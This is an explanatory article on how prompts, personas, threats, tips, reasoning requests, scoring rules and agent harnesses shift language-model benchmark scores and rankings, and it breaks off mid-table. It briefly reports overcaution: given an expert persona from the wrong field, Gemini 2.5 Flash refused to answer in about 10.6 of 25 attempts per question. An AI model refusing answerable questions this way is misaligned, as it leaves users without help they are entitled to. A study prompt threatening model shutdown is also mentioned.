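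On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona significantly raised any model's accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models had no significant gain from any expert persona, but Gemini 2.0 Flash improved significantly with five of the personas. The engineering expert persona raised its accuracy by 8.9 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 14.8).

Personas with little knowledge had clearer effects. On GPQA Diamond, all three of these personas lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's. The models still had their knowledge but used less of it, presumably because they were imitating the persona. However, the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points (p = 0.005). This may be due to chance. If no persona had any effect and the 66 comparisons on this benchmark were independent, at least one p-value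 that low would still appear about 28% of the time.

A role can also stop a model from answering. As an expert in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in about 10.6 of 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

The baseline prompt in these tests described every model as "a very intelligent assistant". The results therefore show the effect of an expert role relative to this milder praise, and a comparison with no role at all might have come out differently.

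### Threats and tips

Another Wharton report, *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), tested eight prompts that threaten the model, offer it money or appeal to its sympathy. One promised a trillion-dollar tip and another threatened to kick a puppy. Five models answered the GPQA Diamond questions and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, again 25 times each.

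That makes 40 comparisons with the baseline on each benchmark, of which about two should be significant by chance. Meincke and colleagues found five significant differences on GPQA Diamond and ten on MMLU-Pro, all but one in two Gemini models. So the prompts affected some models, sometimes for the worse. Adding "This is very important to my career!" changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 4.0 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 6.5. An email threatening to shut the model down caused accuracy to drop sharply because the Gemini models responded to the email instead of the question.

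The most notable gain was close to 10 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro. According to the prompt, the model needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and would earn $1 billion for good work. But the prompt also began "You are an expert at academic questions", and Gemini 2.0 Flash is the only model that improved with expert personas on the same benchmark. The expert role may therefore explain the gain better than the mother's illness or the promised payment.

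### Large changes on single questions

A near-zero average effect can hide large effects on individual questions that cancel out. If a prompt raises accuracy by 40 points on ten questions and lowers it by 40 on ten others, the average does not change.

In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered each GPQA Diamond question 100 times per prompt. Overall accuracy was about the same with both wordings, but GPT-4o's accuracy on single questions differed by up to 60 percentage points, and some questions went better with "please" and others with the order.

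With 100 answers per prompt, a 60-point difference is far too large to be luck, but it may still come from a very small change inside the model. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so if two options are almost equally likely, a slight shift in their probabilities can flip most of the 100 replies at once. At a higher temperature, the same shift might change accuracy by only a few points.

The report on threats and tips used a temperature of 1 and found changes of −35 to +36 points on single questions. These changes are less convincing because they are based on only 25 answers per question for each prompt. On a question that a model gets right half the time, chance alone would produce a gain of 36 points or more about once in 130 comparisons. Across 198 such questions, we would expect one or two gains that large for each prompt. Meincke and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably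 predict which questions a prompt will help. If many of the changes were luck, that could be why. Running the same questions again would show which changes last.

Small tests can also be misleading when a prompt change affects individual questions. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) asked GPT-4o 50 questions in five tones, running each version ten times. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

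Dobariya and Kumar's test found the difference highly significant, but it amounts to two questions out of 50. The test compared ten runs on the same questions, so the gap may not hold for other questions. If the rude prompts had corrected two answers and spoiled none, McNemar's test would give p = 0.5, which is not significant. An earlier study they cite found the opposite effect in older models, with the rudest prompts producing more wrong answers.

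### Right once, usually or always

When a model answers each question many times, the tester must decide how often it has to be right to get credit. Suppose that under prompt A a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and always misses the other 40. Under prompt B, it has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. If the tester asks each question 25 times, the average accuracy is about 60% for both prompts, but other standards separate them:

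| Credit if the model is right | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| At least once in 25 tries | 60% | 100% |
| In more than half of the tries | 60% | 85% |
| Every time | 60% | 0% |

The first standard suits tasks where a program can check the answers and keep a good one, while the last suits tasks where any mistake would be serious.

In the politeness study, Meincke and colleagues tried each question 100 times and counted it as correct at three thresholds: at least 51% of tries right, a stricter level meant to match human error rates, and all 100 right. At the 100% threshold, most prompts barely beat random guessing. That comparison is harsh, because someone guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time on one try but almost never 100 times in a row. Removing the instruction on how to format the answer lowered scores, and this effect was more consistent than the effect of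 politeness.

### Headings without the method beneath them

İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, used the "at least once" standard in a preregistered study of code generation. The study tested a prompt of nearly 5,000 tokens that told a model to work like the philosopher Karl Popper, by treating each program as a conjecture and trying to refute it with severe tests.

İşcan compared the full prompt with the bare task and with two controls. One kept the headings, including Popper's terms, but removed the procedure beneath them. The other replaced everything with general programming advice of the same length. The small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, had eight tries at each of 164 problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one try at 163 of them. Automated tests checked whether the programs worked.

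| Prompt | Small model, right at least once in eight | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one try |
|---|---|---|
| Bare task | 34.8% | 95.1% |
| Headings only | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| Full prompt | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| General advice | 54.3% | 96.9% |

The small model gained 22 points with the headings alone, the same as with the full prompt. With each prompt it solved 12 problems that it missed with the other, and the interval for the difference in scores runs from −6.1 to +6.1 points.

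As İşcan points out, this does not isolate the effect of Popper's terms, because the headings contained them too. The general advice contained none of them and scored within 2.4 points of the full prompt, which suggests that they matter little. The headings also came with a specification of the output, and the grader had to extract a working function from each reply. Some of the 22 points may therefore come from functions that were easier to extract.

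The size of the gain depends on how success is measured. On the first try, the small model solved 5.5% of problems with the bare task and 37.2% with the full prompt, a gain of nearly 32 points. İşcan did not collect first-try results for the two controls, so the controls may not match the full prompt for a user who takes the first answer.

Terminology did influence a language model judge. İşcan gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a reply that contained some of the prompt's labels but no code or procedure. The model gave the reply 10 of 20 points for substance, while genuine replies to the matching prompt averaged 14. A researcher who relied on such a judge could conclude that Popper's vocabulary had improved the programs.

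### What a codebook adds

Researchers who hire people to sort text into categories give them a codebook, which defines the categories, explains the background and often includes worked examples. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, turned three codebooks from economics experiments into prompts with little editing. One task was to decide whether a chat message contained a promise. The other two were to judge how many steps of strategic reasoning a player's message showed, one in a voting game and the other in coordination games.

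The researchers tested every combination of short or full category instructions, four lengths of background on the experiment and, for the two strategy tasks, four lengths of theory. They then added the examples to the shortest and fullest prompts. Each cell below gives accuracy with one-line instructions, then with the full text, then with the full text and examples. Accuracy means matching the labels that two people had agreed on.

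| Model | Promises (%) | Voting game (%) | Coordination games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2 → 74.2 → 88.2 | 47.4 → 81.3 → 84.0 | 49.6 → 81.0 → 81.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 → 66.2 → 86.7 | 50.1 → 83.0 → 83.6 | 43.6 → 74.6 → 77.8 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9 → 64.3 → 72.0 | 52.5 → 70.2 → 78.3 | 53.1 → 68.9 → 70.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 → 63.3 → 78.5 | 53.1 → 70.8 → 82.8 | 38.8 → 64.4 → 68.2 |

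The paper's headline figure of 82–88% agreement fits only GPT 5.4. Across all four models, the range is 68–88%.

On the strategy tasks, the full text added 31–34 points for the two larger models and 16–26 for the two smaller ones. In the voting game, the smaller models did best with full category instructions and little or no background, so extra text can also lower their scores.

The full text hardly helped with promises, probably because models already know what a promise is. The examples added 14.0 points for GPT 5.4, perhaps because they showed what these particular annotators counted as a promise. That was far from obvious, since the two annotators' agreement before they settled their differences was only 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

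A codebook is the same for every item, but it still adds information because it supplies the definitions behind the answer key. Reasoning did not make up for the lack of those definitions. When GPT 5.4 had only one-line instructions, setting its reasoning to high lowered its accuracy on the voting game by 11.5 points. When it had the full codebook, reasoning made no significant difference on any task.

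Çelebi and Penczynski also varied the form of the prompt by changing headings and bullet points, and by adding or removing a role or a sentence that named the kind of task. Their figures imply that 30 of 84 such comparisons were significant with one-line instructions, but only 6 of 84 with the full text. The effects had no consistent direction. For GPT 5.4 with the full text, the significant gains were between 2.8 and 3.6 points, and all involved the sentence naming the task. A role alone never had a significant effect with the full text. Translating a prompt without examples into another language and back changed accuracy by less than 1 point.

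Formatting affected the smallest Qwen model most. With one-line instructions, six of its 12 formatting comparisons were significant, compared with one to three for each other model. But roles and task descriptions affected the large Qwen model about as often as the small ones, so size does not fully explain which models are sensitive to prompt form.

The researchers advise improving definitions and examples before working on style. They add that codebooks from experimental economics are unusually precise, so form may matter more where the categories are vague.

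### Fuller instructions for marking essays

The effect of adding content to a prompt varies by model. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (June 2026), Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues had three models mark 153 psychology essays from three British universities. They gave each model 27 prompts, which combined three levels of marking criteria, three levels of information about the usual spread of grades, and three methods of reaching a mark, the only content-neutral factor.

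For Gemini 3 Flash, the criteria explained 57% of the variation in error between prompts. The method explained 35% for GPT-5.4 and 32% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the grade information explained 24% for Claude Opus 4.6. These estimates are rough, and the interval for GPT-5.4's 35% runs from 8% to 60%. The evidence that the models differ is also mostly that some factors were significant for one model but not for another, which is weaker evidence than a direct test.

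At one university, the worst result came from Gemini with the full criteria and the grade information. Its typical error was 13.9 marks, compared with 11.4 for giving every essay the average mark. At another, the best result came from Gemini with no criteria. Corsi and colleagues report gaps of about 4 to 5 marks between the best and worst results at each university, but those results come from different models, so the prompts alone did not cause the gaps. Picking the extremes from so many results on about 50 essays per university also exaggerates the gaps.

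### How small an effect these studies could miss

*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Personas, politeness and capital letters changed its accuracy by less than 2 points, although a gain of about 1 point remains possible. To show that these effects were small, and not just undetected, the paper set a margin in advance and checked that the whole confidence interval lay within it. Personas and politeness passed the same test on four of seven other models.

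As with the codebooks, adding information helped Jev when the prompt had lacked it. A one-line description of each option added 10.7 to 25.0 points when the options had vague or invented names, and almost nothing when the names were clear.

The other studies could have missed larger effects. In the persona study, the intervals for the two gains given above extend about 6 or 7 points either side of the estimate, so a true gain of 3 points would usually not be significant. The codebook study required a p-value below 0.001. If a tenth of the answers changed between two prompts, a gain would have needed to be about 3 points on the promise task and 5 on the voting game to meet that threshold. In the coding study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 already scored 95.1% on the bare task, so a 5-point gain was almost impossible.

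These results are strong evidence against the claim that giving a model an expert role, threatening it or offering it a tip reliably raises scores on hard multiple-choice questions by 10 points or more. They do not rule out gains of 1 to 3 points, or larger gains in particular models. Several expert personas raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro but not that of its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a result may not carry over even to another model in the same family.

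## Re-running a leaderboard with different prompts

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on the same benchmark, so a prompt that helps some models more than others can change the order. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a set of public leaderboards from Stanford University, usually tests every model with one fixed prompt. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) re-ran seven HELM benchmarks on six models from 2024 and 2025, adding four other prompting methods. When they took each model's best result, scores rose by about 6 percentage points on average and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. These figures come from the latest version of the study; the first version covered fewer models and reported smaller changes.

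The seven benchmarks are MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and four medical ones. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate a value from a patient's notes, Medec tests whether it can find errors in clinical text, and HeadQA and MedBullets contain exam questions.

### Five ways of prompting

The new prompts came from DSPy, software that treats a prompt as a set of parts that a program can change and test. The average scores below cover all six models and seven benchmarks.

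| Method | What the prompt contains | Added tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | HELM's instruction and the question | – | 60.5% |
| Zero-Shot Predict | The same instruction in DSPy's layout | 138 | 61.4% |
| Zero-Shot CoT | The same again, plus a request for reasoning | 164 | 66.2% |
| BFRS | Reasoning, plus up to three solved examples chosen by search | 1,741 | 66.5% |
| MIPROv2 | Reasoning, with both the examples and the instruction chosen by search | 1,816 | 66.2% |

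BFRS first has the model answer training questions and keeps its successful answers as possible examples. It then tries 16 random sets of these examples on separate validation questions and keeps the set that scores best. MIPROv2 also has a language model write new instructions. It tries 13 combinations of instructions and examples, using the results so far to decide which to try next.

Neither search used the leaderboard's test questions. Most benchmarks had hundreds or thousands of training questions and 60 to 100 validation questions, but MMLU-Pro had only 35 of each. A score on 35 questions has a standard error of about 8 points, so a search can easily pick a poor prompt. This may have happened with Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 56.5% on MMLU-Pro with MIPROv2's prompt, 64.7% with HELM's and 68.5% with the plain request for reasoning.

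### Why reasoning made most of the difference

DSPy's layout added 0.9 points to the average, and asking the model to reason added 4.8. The two searches added almost nothing more, although their prompts were over ten times as long. Most of the gain therefore came from the request for reasoning, which gives the model no new knowledge.

The request helped most on benchmarks that require a model to work something out. It added 9.6 points on MedCalc-Bench and 7.0 on MMLU-Pro, but only 2 to 3 on HeadQA and Medec. Aali and colleagues suggest that HeadQA scores were already close to their ceiling and that models lacked some of the knowledge Medec requires, which reasoning can't supply.

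Aali and colleagues also ran the searched prompts on MedCalc-Bench with the reasoning removed. Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, averaged 8.7% across three prompts without reasoning and 21.7% across three with it. Its scores also varied less with reasoning (a standard deviation of 1.0 points, compared with 3.5 without). They report this as an observation about these models and don't offer a theory to explain it.

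Asking the models to reason raised the average scores of five of them by 4.3 to 9.7 points. The average for the sixth, o3-mini, which reasons by default, fell from 73.2% to 72.7%. HELM's baseline had therefore compared a model that always reasons with five that had not been asked to, which probably explains much of the change in the rankings.

### Which rankings changed

The table shows one reversal from each of the five benchmarks. The last column uses each model's best score among DSPy's four methods.

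| Benchmark | Models | HELM baseline | Best DSPy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3-mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1 / 76.3 | 78.4 / 80.6 |
| MedCalc-Bench | o3-mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 / 21.0 | 34.7 / 35.3 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash / GPT-4o | 84.0 / 81.1 | 84.2 / 90.7 |
| GPQA | GPT-4o / Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5 / 40.4 | 52.5 / 56.3 |
| Medec | Gemini 2.0 Flash / Llama 3.3 70B | 59.6 / 52.9 | 60.8 / 62.0 |

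Most of the new leads are small. If we treat the two models' results as independent, only GPT-4o's 6.5-point lead on GSM8K is clearly more than chance. On MedCalc-Bench, o3-mini clearly lost its 13-point lead, but Claude's new 0.6-point lead could easily be due to chance.

Changes in the gap between two models' scores can matter more than changes in their rank. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B led Qwen3 4B by 19.8 points with HELM's prompt. The two were level when each used its best prompt, although Llama is about 18 times larger.

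Aali and colleagues chose each model's best method after seeing the test scores, which slightly favours the new prompts. But the main results don't depend on that choice. Giving every model the plain request for reasoning raises the average by 5.7 points and changes the ranking on the same five benchmarks.

The study also found that Qwen3 4B's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 65.4% with DSPy's basic layout to 78.8% with a prompt from MIPROv2. That is slightly above the 78.4% on HELM's public leaderboard for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model. But nobody had searched for a better prompt for DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison is unequal and doesn't show that the small model is as good.

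### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

A well-known case of unequal prompting dates from December 2023, when Google announced its Gemini models. Google's publicity set a score of 90.0% on MMLU for Gemini Ultra, the largest of them, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google added a note that the evaluations of earlier models used different prompting techniques. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives both models' scores under both methods:

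| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 reasoning chains | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra by 2.8 points |
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |

In the first method, Gemini wrote 32 separate chains of thought for each question. If enough of them reached the same answer, that became the final answer. Otherwise, the model gave its most probable answer without a chain of thought. Google set the required level of agreement using validation questions.

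The headline compared Gemini's score in the first row with GPT-4's in the second. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out at the time that Gemini Ultra trailed GPT-4 when both used five examples. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so chance in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain either lead.

Google could fairly say that Gemini Ultra did better with 32 chains. Its claim that the model was the first to pass the human expert level of 89.8% also depended on that method, because the model scored 6 points below that level with five examples. Using 32 chains takes far more computation, since it requires 32 long answers for every question instead of one short one.

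### Four rules for choosing a winner

Suppose that two invented models, A and B, take the same test with three prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Best | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 78 | 80 | 80 | 76 | 70 |
| Model B | 74 | 75 | 76 | 76 | 75 | 74 |

B scores higher with prompt 1, and A scores higher with prompts 2 and 3. A's best score and average are higher than B's, but its worst score is lower. If each developer compares its own model's best score with the other model's score on prompt 1, both can advertise a 6-point lead, A's developer with 80 to 74 and B's with 76 to 70.

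Giving every model the same prompt shows which one does better with that wording. This suits a company that wants to replace the model in an existing product without rewriting its instructions. It also takes little effort, and no developer can gain by searching harder than the others for a good prompt. HELM's creators chose simple, generic prompts because they wanted models to work without "model-specific incantations". However, a shared prompt may happen to suit one model better than the others. The International Network warns that a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what that model could do.

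**Best prompt for each model.** Scoring each model with its own best prompt shows what it can do when prompted well, which matters to a company that will tune its own prompts and to anyone who needs to know the limits of a model's ability. A fair comparison gives each model the same amount of searching and scores the winning prompts on items not used in the search. Even then, the result depends on the search method. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B scored 55.1% with a prompt found by GEPA, another prompt optimiser, and 68.6% with the prompts found by BFRS and MIPROv2. *DSPy* (2023), the paper that introduced the software, argues that a comparison of models on GSM8K is well defined only if it names both the program and the method used to optimise it.

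Averaging a model's scores over several prompts estimates how well it will do for people who each phrase a request in their own way. The average uses every result and is less sensitive to one lucky wording, but it depends on which prompts are included and how each is weighted. In the invented example, A leads by 1 point if all three prompts are equally common. If half of all users write something like prompt 1 and the rest split evenly between the other two, B leads by 0.25 points.

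A model's worst score across the prompts shows what a user can count on when the wording is unlucky. This measure suits tasks where a failure does more harm than a success does good, and the International Network suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk. Adding prompts can lower the worst score but never raise it, so all models must be tested on the same list. A single garbled prompt can also determine the result.

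The choice of rule also changes which model ranks higher on real scores. Across the five methods on MedCalc-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a higher best score than o3-mini (35.3% to 34.7%). But o3-mini has a higher average (34.1% to 29.1%) and a higher worst score (33.4% to 20.6%). If the list contained only the three methods that ask for reasoning, Claude's average would be 0.3 points higher than o3-mini's.

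### Getting every version right

The worst score in a table is an average over items, so it doesn't show how many items a model gets right under every prompt. In the invented example, A misses 30%, 22% and 20% of the items under the three prompts. It gets only 28% right under all three if it misses different items each time, and 70% if the misses overlap as much as possible. The range for B is 25% to 74%, so the table doesn't show which model is more consistent.

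*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) measured this kind of consistency directly. The benchmark has 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times.

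The strictest score estimates how often a model would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of a family's four questions four times. If *c* of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

The family's score is the product of this figure across its four questions. A question with five right answers out of six gets 5/15, so one mistake in the family's 24 answers lowers its score from 1 to 1/3.

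The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a question counted only if all 16 tries were right. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score under this stricter rule, at 92.4%. The order of the models changed little, but the gaps grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. GPT-6.1 Sol led Gemini 4 Carbon by 0.5 points on a single try and trailed it by 1.4 on the strict score, but both differences are well within the margins of error.

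A strict score is bound to be lower. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 tries right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did much better because they tended to get the same few questions wrong repeatedly. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

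The drop from about 97% to 86% therefore measures more than sensitivity to wording. The variants can also change names, colours or the layout of a picture, and some have different answers from the original. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while there were few mistakes on the other three questions, so that variant may be harder.

The results also overstate how often models fail at easy tasks, because the researchers kept only questions and variants that at least one model had got wrong in an earlier trial. The questions weren't trivial for people either. Four people tried each original question, and all four were right on only 63% of them. That figure compares different people, so it doesn't measure how consistent one person would be.

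### What to disclose

Readers can't tell which rule a leaderboard follows unless the evaluator states it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and the kind of use it represents. It also recommends that they describe the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest.

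Official guidance on benchmark testing is new and voluntary. NIST released a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. One of its three parts covers analyzing and reporting results. The International Network's July 2026 guidance builds on that draft. It says scoring should always be the same for every model, while prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

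For each model, a report should give the full prompt, any solved examples, the number of answers taken per question and how they were combined into one score. Kelly and colleagues provide most of this. They used no solved examples, system prompt or tools, and took six answers to every question with each provider's default sampling settings. They also published the instructions for the model that graded the answers.

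They also list the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it replies, which can by itself determine which model ranks higher. At the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra beat the older GPT-6 Astra on the strict score, 92.4% to 83.4%. At the low setting, the newer model's score was at least 18 points lower and the older model's only 2.5 points lower, which put the older model ahead by at least 6 points.

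If evaluators searched for better prompts, they should say how many they tried, on which data, and how they chose the final one. The International Network asks for a record of each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Aali and colleagues add that leaderboards should report scores under several prompts and the search budget, because otherwise developers can climb the rankings by tuning prompts.

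Scores can also depend on who ran the test and which company hosted the model. OpenAI measured GPT-4's score with five examples, and Google measured GPT-4's score with 32 chains. Companies that host the same model can run it with different settings, some of which reduce its abilities, so the International Network recommends recording the provider as well as the model's version.

Readers also need a measure of uncertainty. ISED gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on 100 questions, a gap that may be due to chance.

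ISED advises holding back a large share of test questions, because developers may train new models on published ones, intentionally or not. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions. Evaluators who withhold questions can still publish the wording around them and, under anonymous item numbers, which questions each model got right or wrong. That is enough for anyone to run a paired comparison.

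## AI agents under different test setups

An AI agent is a model that repeatedly reads the current state of a task, chooses an action and sees the result. Over hundreds of steps, its score depends heavily on how much it can remember of the earlier ones, which depends on the software around the model. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

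ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple grid games with no instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with the number people needed. A score of 100% means the agent completed every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

### What differed between the two setups

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, explained its two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September, when it tested that earlier model. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets long, this harness uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

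The differences that ARC Prize describes are therefore in memory. It mentions no extra facts about the games and no extra tools in the adapter. It let the model write and run code only in a separate setup called PRO-LONG, whose results it treats as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A bigger budget can't explain the gap either, because the adapter runs cost less at every level of reasoning effort:

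| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

GPT-6 Astra scored higher with the adapter at the "none" effort setting than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The model presumably has little hidden reasoning to preserve at "none", so much of the 61.5-point gain there may come from compaction. Oddly, with the standard harness, the model scored half as much at low effort as at "none". This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does its working in visible text, some of which it can keep as notes.

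The adapter's extra memory adds no knowledge, because it contains only what the model has already seen or worked out. But it removes part of the task, because a model using the standard harness has to decide what will matter later and write it down.

Prompt wording affects the standard setup too. Earlier in the year, ARC Prize rewrote its default instructions to explicitly invite models to carry context forward, and announced the change in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable, even though both come from the standard setup.

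### One model, three setups

OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI staff describe examining games that GPT-5.6 Sol had played badly. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

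OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI does not give a score for each change alone, so we don't know how much each contributed. It estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went much further with the same model in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using a harness called Schema. With Schema, the model writes a program that imitates the game, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan.

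| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, long history summarised | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

Schema's 57-point lead over OpenAI's setup doesn't isolate the effect of writing programs. Zeng and colleagues used a higher effort setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. This inflates the score by favoring lucky runs, just as picking the best of several prompts does. Their 99% result used two models, with Claude Fable 5 replaying the games on which Claude Opus 4.8 had done badly.

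Agents can also keep their memory in ordinary files. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used an open model to build an agent that saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts this way. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of a competition that allowed nine hours on a single graphics card and no internet access. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices together, including some further training of the model, so memory alone doesn't explain the score.

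### A model at 30% and a setup at 100%

In August 2026, several websites reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3 by itself and 100% with a better harness. Four Signals' *The Model Scored 30%. The Harness Scored 100%* (2026) summarises an article by Sergei Parfenov, and SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch story of 21 August. Both are based on work by researchers at NVIDIA, who ran the model in a harness called AVO that manages its memory and adds a supervisor.

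The 30% matches the 30.16% listed for Claude Opus 5 in ARC Prize's *Results*. Those scores appear to come from the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish, because the 7.78% listed for GPT-5.6 Sol is that model's semi-private score. The 100% comes from the public games, so the 70-point gap probably reflects different games as well as different setups.

The choice of games probably doesn't explain most of the gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard harness scored only 5.5 points higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones. But developers can play the public games and tune a harness to them, so a perfect score on those games doesn't show that the harness would do as well on new ones.

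Four Signals attributes the gap entirely to the code around the model, but also reports that the team behind the 100% results says it ran no controlled ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to see what each contributes. The results are good evidence that Claude Opus 5 can solve these games with the right support, but they don't show which kind of support mattered.

### A forced answer that switched off thinking

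A much smaller technical choice changed the rankings on a benchmark about US taxes and benefits. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) asks 46 models to calculate up to 18 amounts for each of 100 households. To make the answers easy to read, the benchmark forced many models to reply through an answer tool, a fixed form that the model fills in. Forcing Claude models to use the tool switches off their extended thinking, so three of them answered without it, while other ranked models could reason first.

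PolicyEngine then reran the affected models with the tool available but optional:

| Model | Original score and rank | Score and rank with an optional tool | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0%, 20th | 90.0%, 10th | Thinking switched on |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.8%, 7th | 91.7%, 6th | Answer format only |

Claude Fable 5.1, which was not one of the three, reasoned both times. It rejects forced calls, so it had first answered in a plain structured format. Its gain of 0.9 points suggests that the answer format matters little and that most of Claude Opus 5's 6-point gain came from reasoning. The comparison is only a rough control because the two models started from different formats.

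The new ranks are provisional because PolicyEngine compared the reruns with other models' original scores, and some of those models might also score higher if the tool were optional. PolicyEngine has left the main board unchanged, noted the reruns beside it, and plans to make the tool optional for every model in the next version.

The effect resembles that of the direct-answer prompts discussed earlier, but here a setting in the request caused it, so comparing the prompts word for word would not have revealed the problem.

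### How well an agent works and how long it keeps trying

On a long task, an agent can also score badly because it stops too soon. An experiment from June 2026 separated the effect of stopping early from the quality of the agent's work. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a prompt that would make a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write poems a hidden judge would like. The agent could submit batches of poems to the judge and see their scores, up to a fixed number of poems. It then submitted a final prompt, and the judge rated the poems produced from that prompt to determine the result.

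The researchers divide performance into efficiency, the gain per unit of resource, and propensity, how much of the resource the agent uses before it stops. If progress were steady, the two would simply multiply:

total gain = gain per scored poem × number of scored poems used

If an agent gains 2 points per 100 scored poems and stops after 1,000 of the 10,000 it is allowed, it gains 20 points. Doubling its efficiency or its propensity would raise that to 40, and doubling both would raise it to 80. Real progress slows as the easy improvements run out, so the actual gains would be smaller.

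Propensity was a problem in the experiment. When the researchers allowed more scored poems, the agents used more of them but a smaller share of the total. The researchers tried several changes to the harness and two pieces of added advice. One said that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible. The other recommended testing very different hypotheses, running controlled comparisons and continuing to improve.

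| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telling the agent that high scores are possible | Higher scores without using more scored poems |
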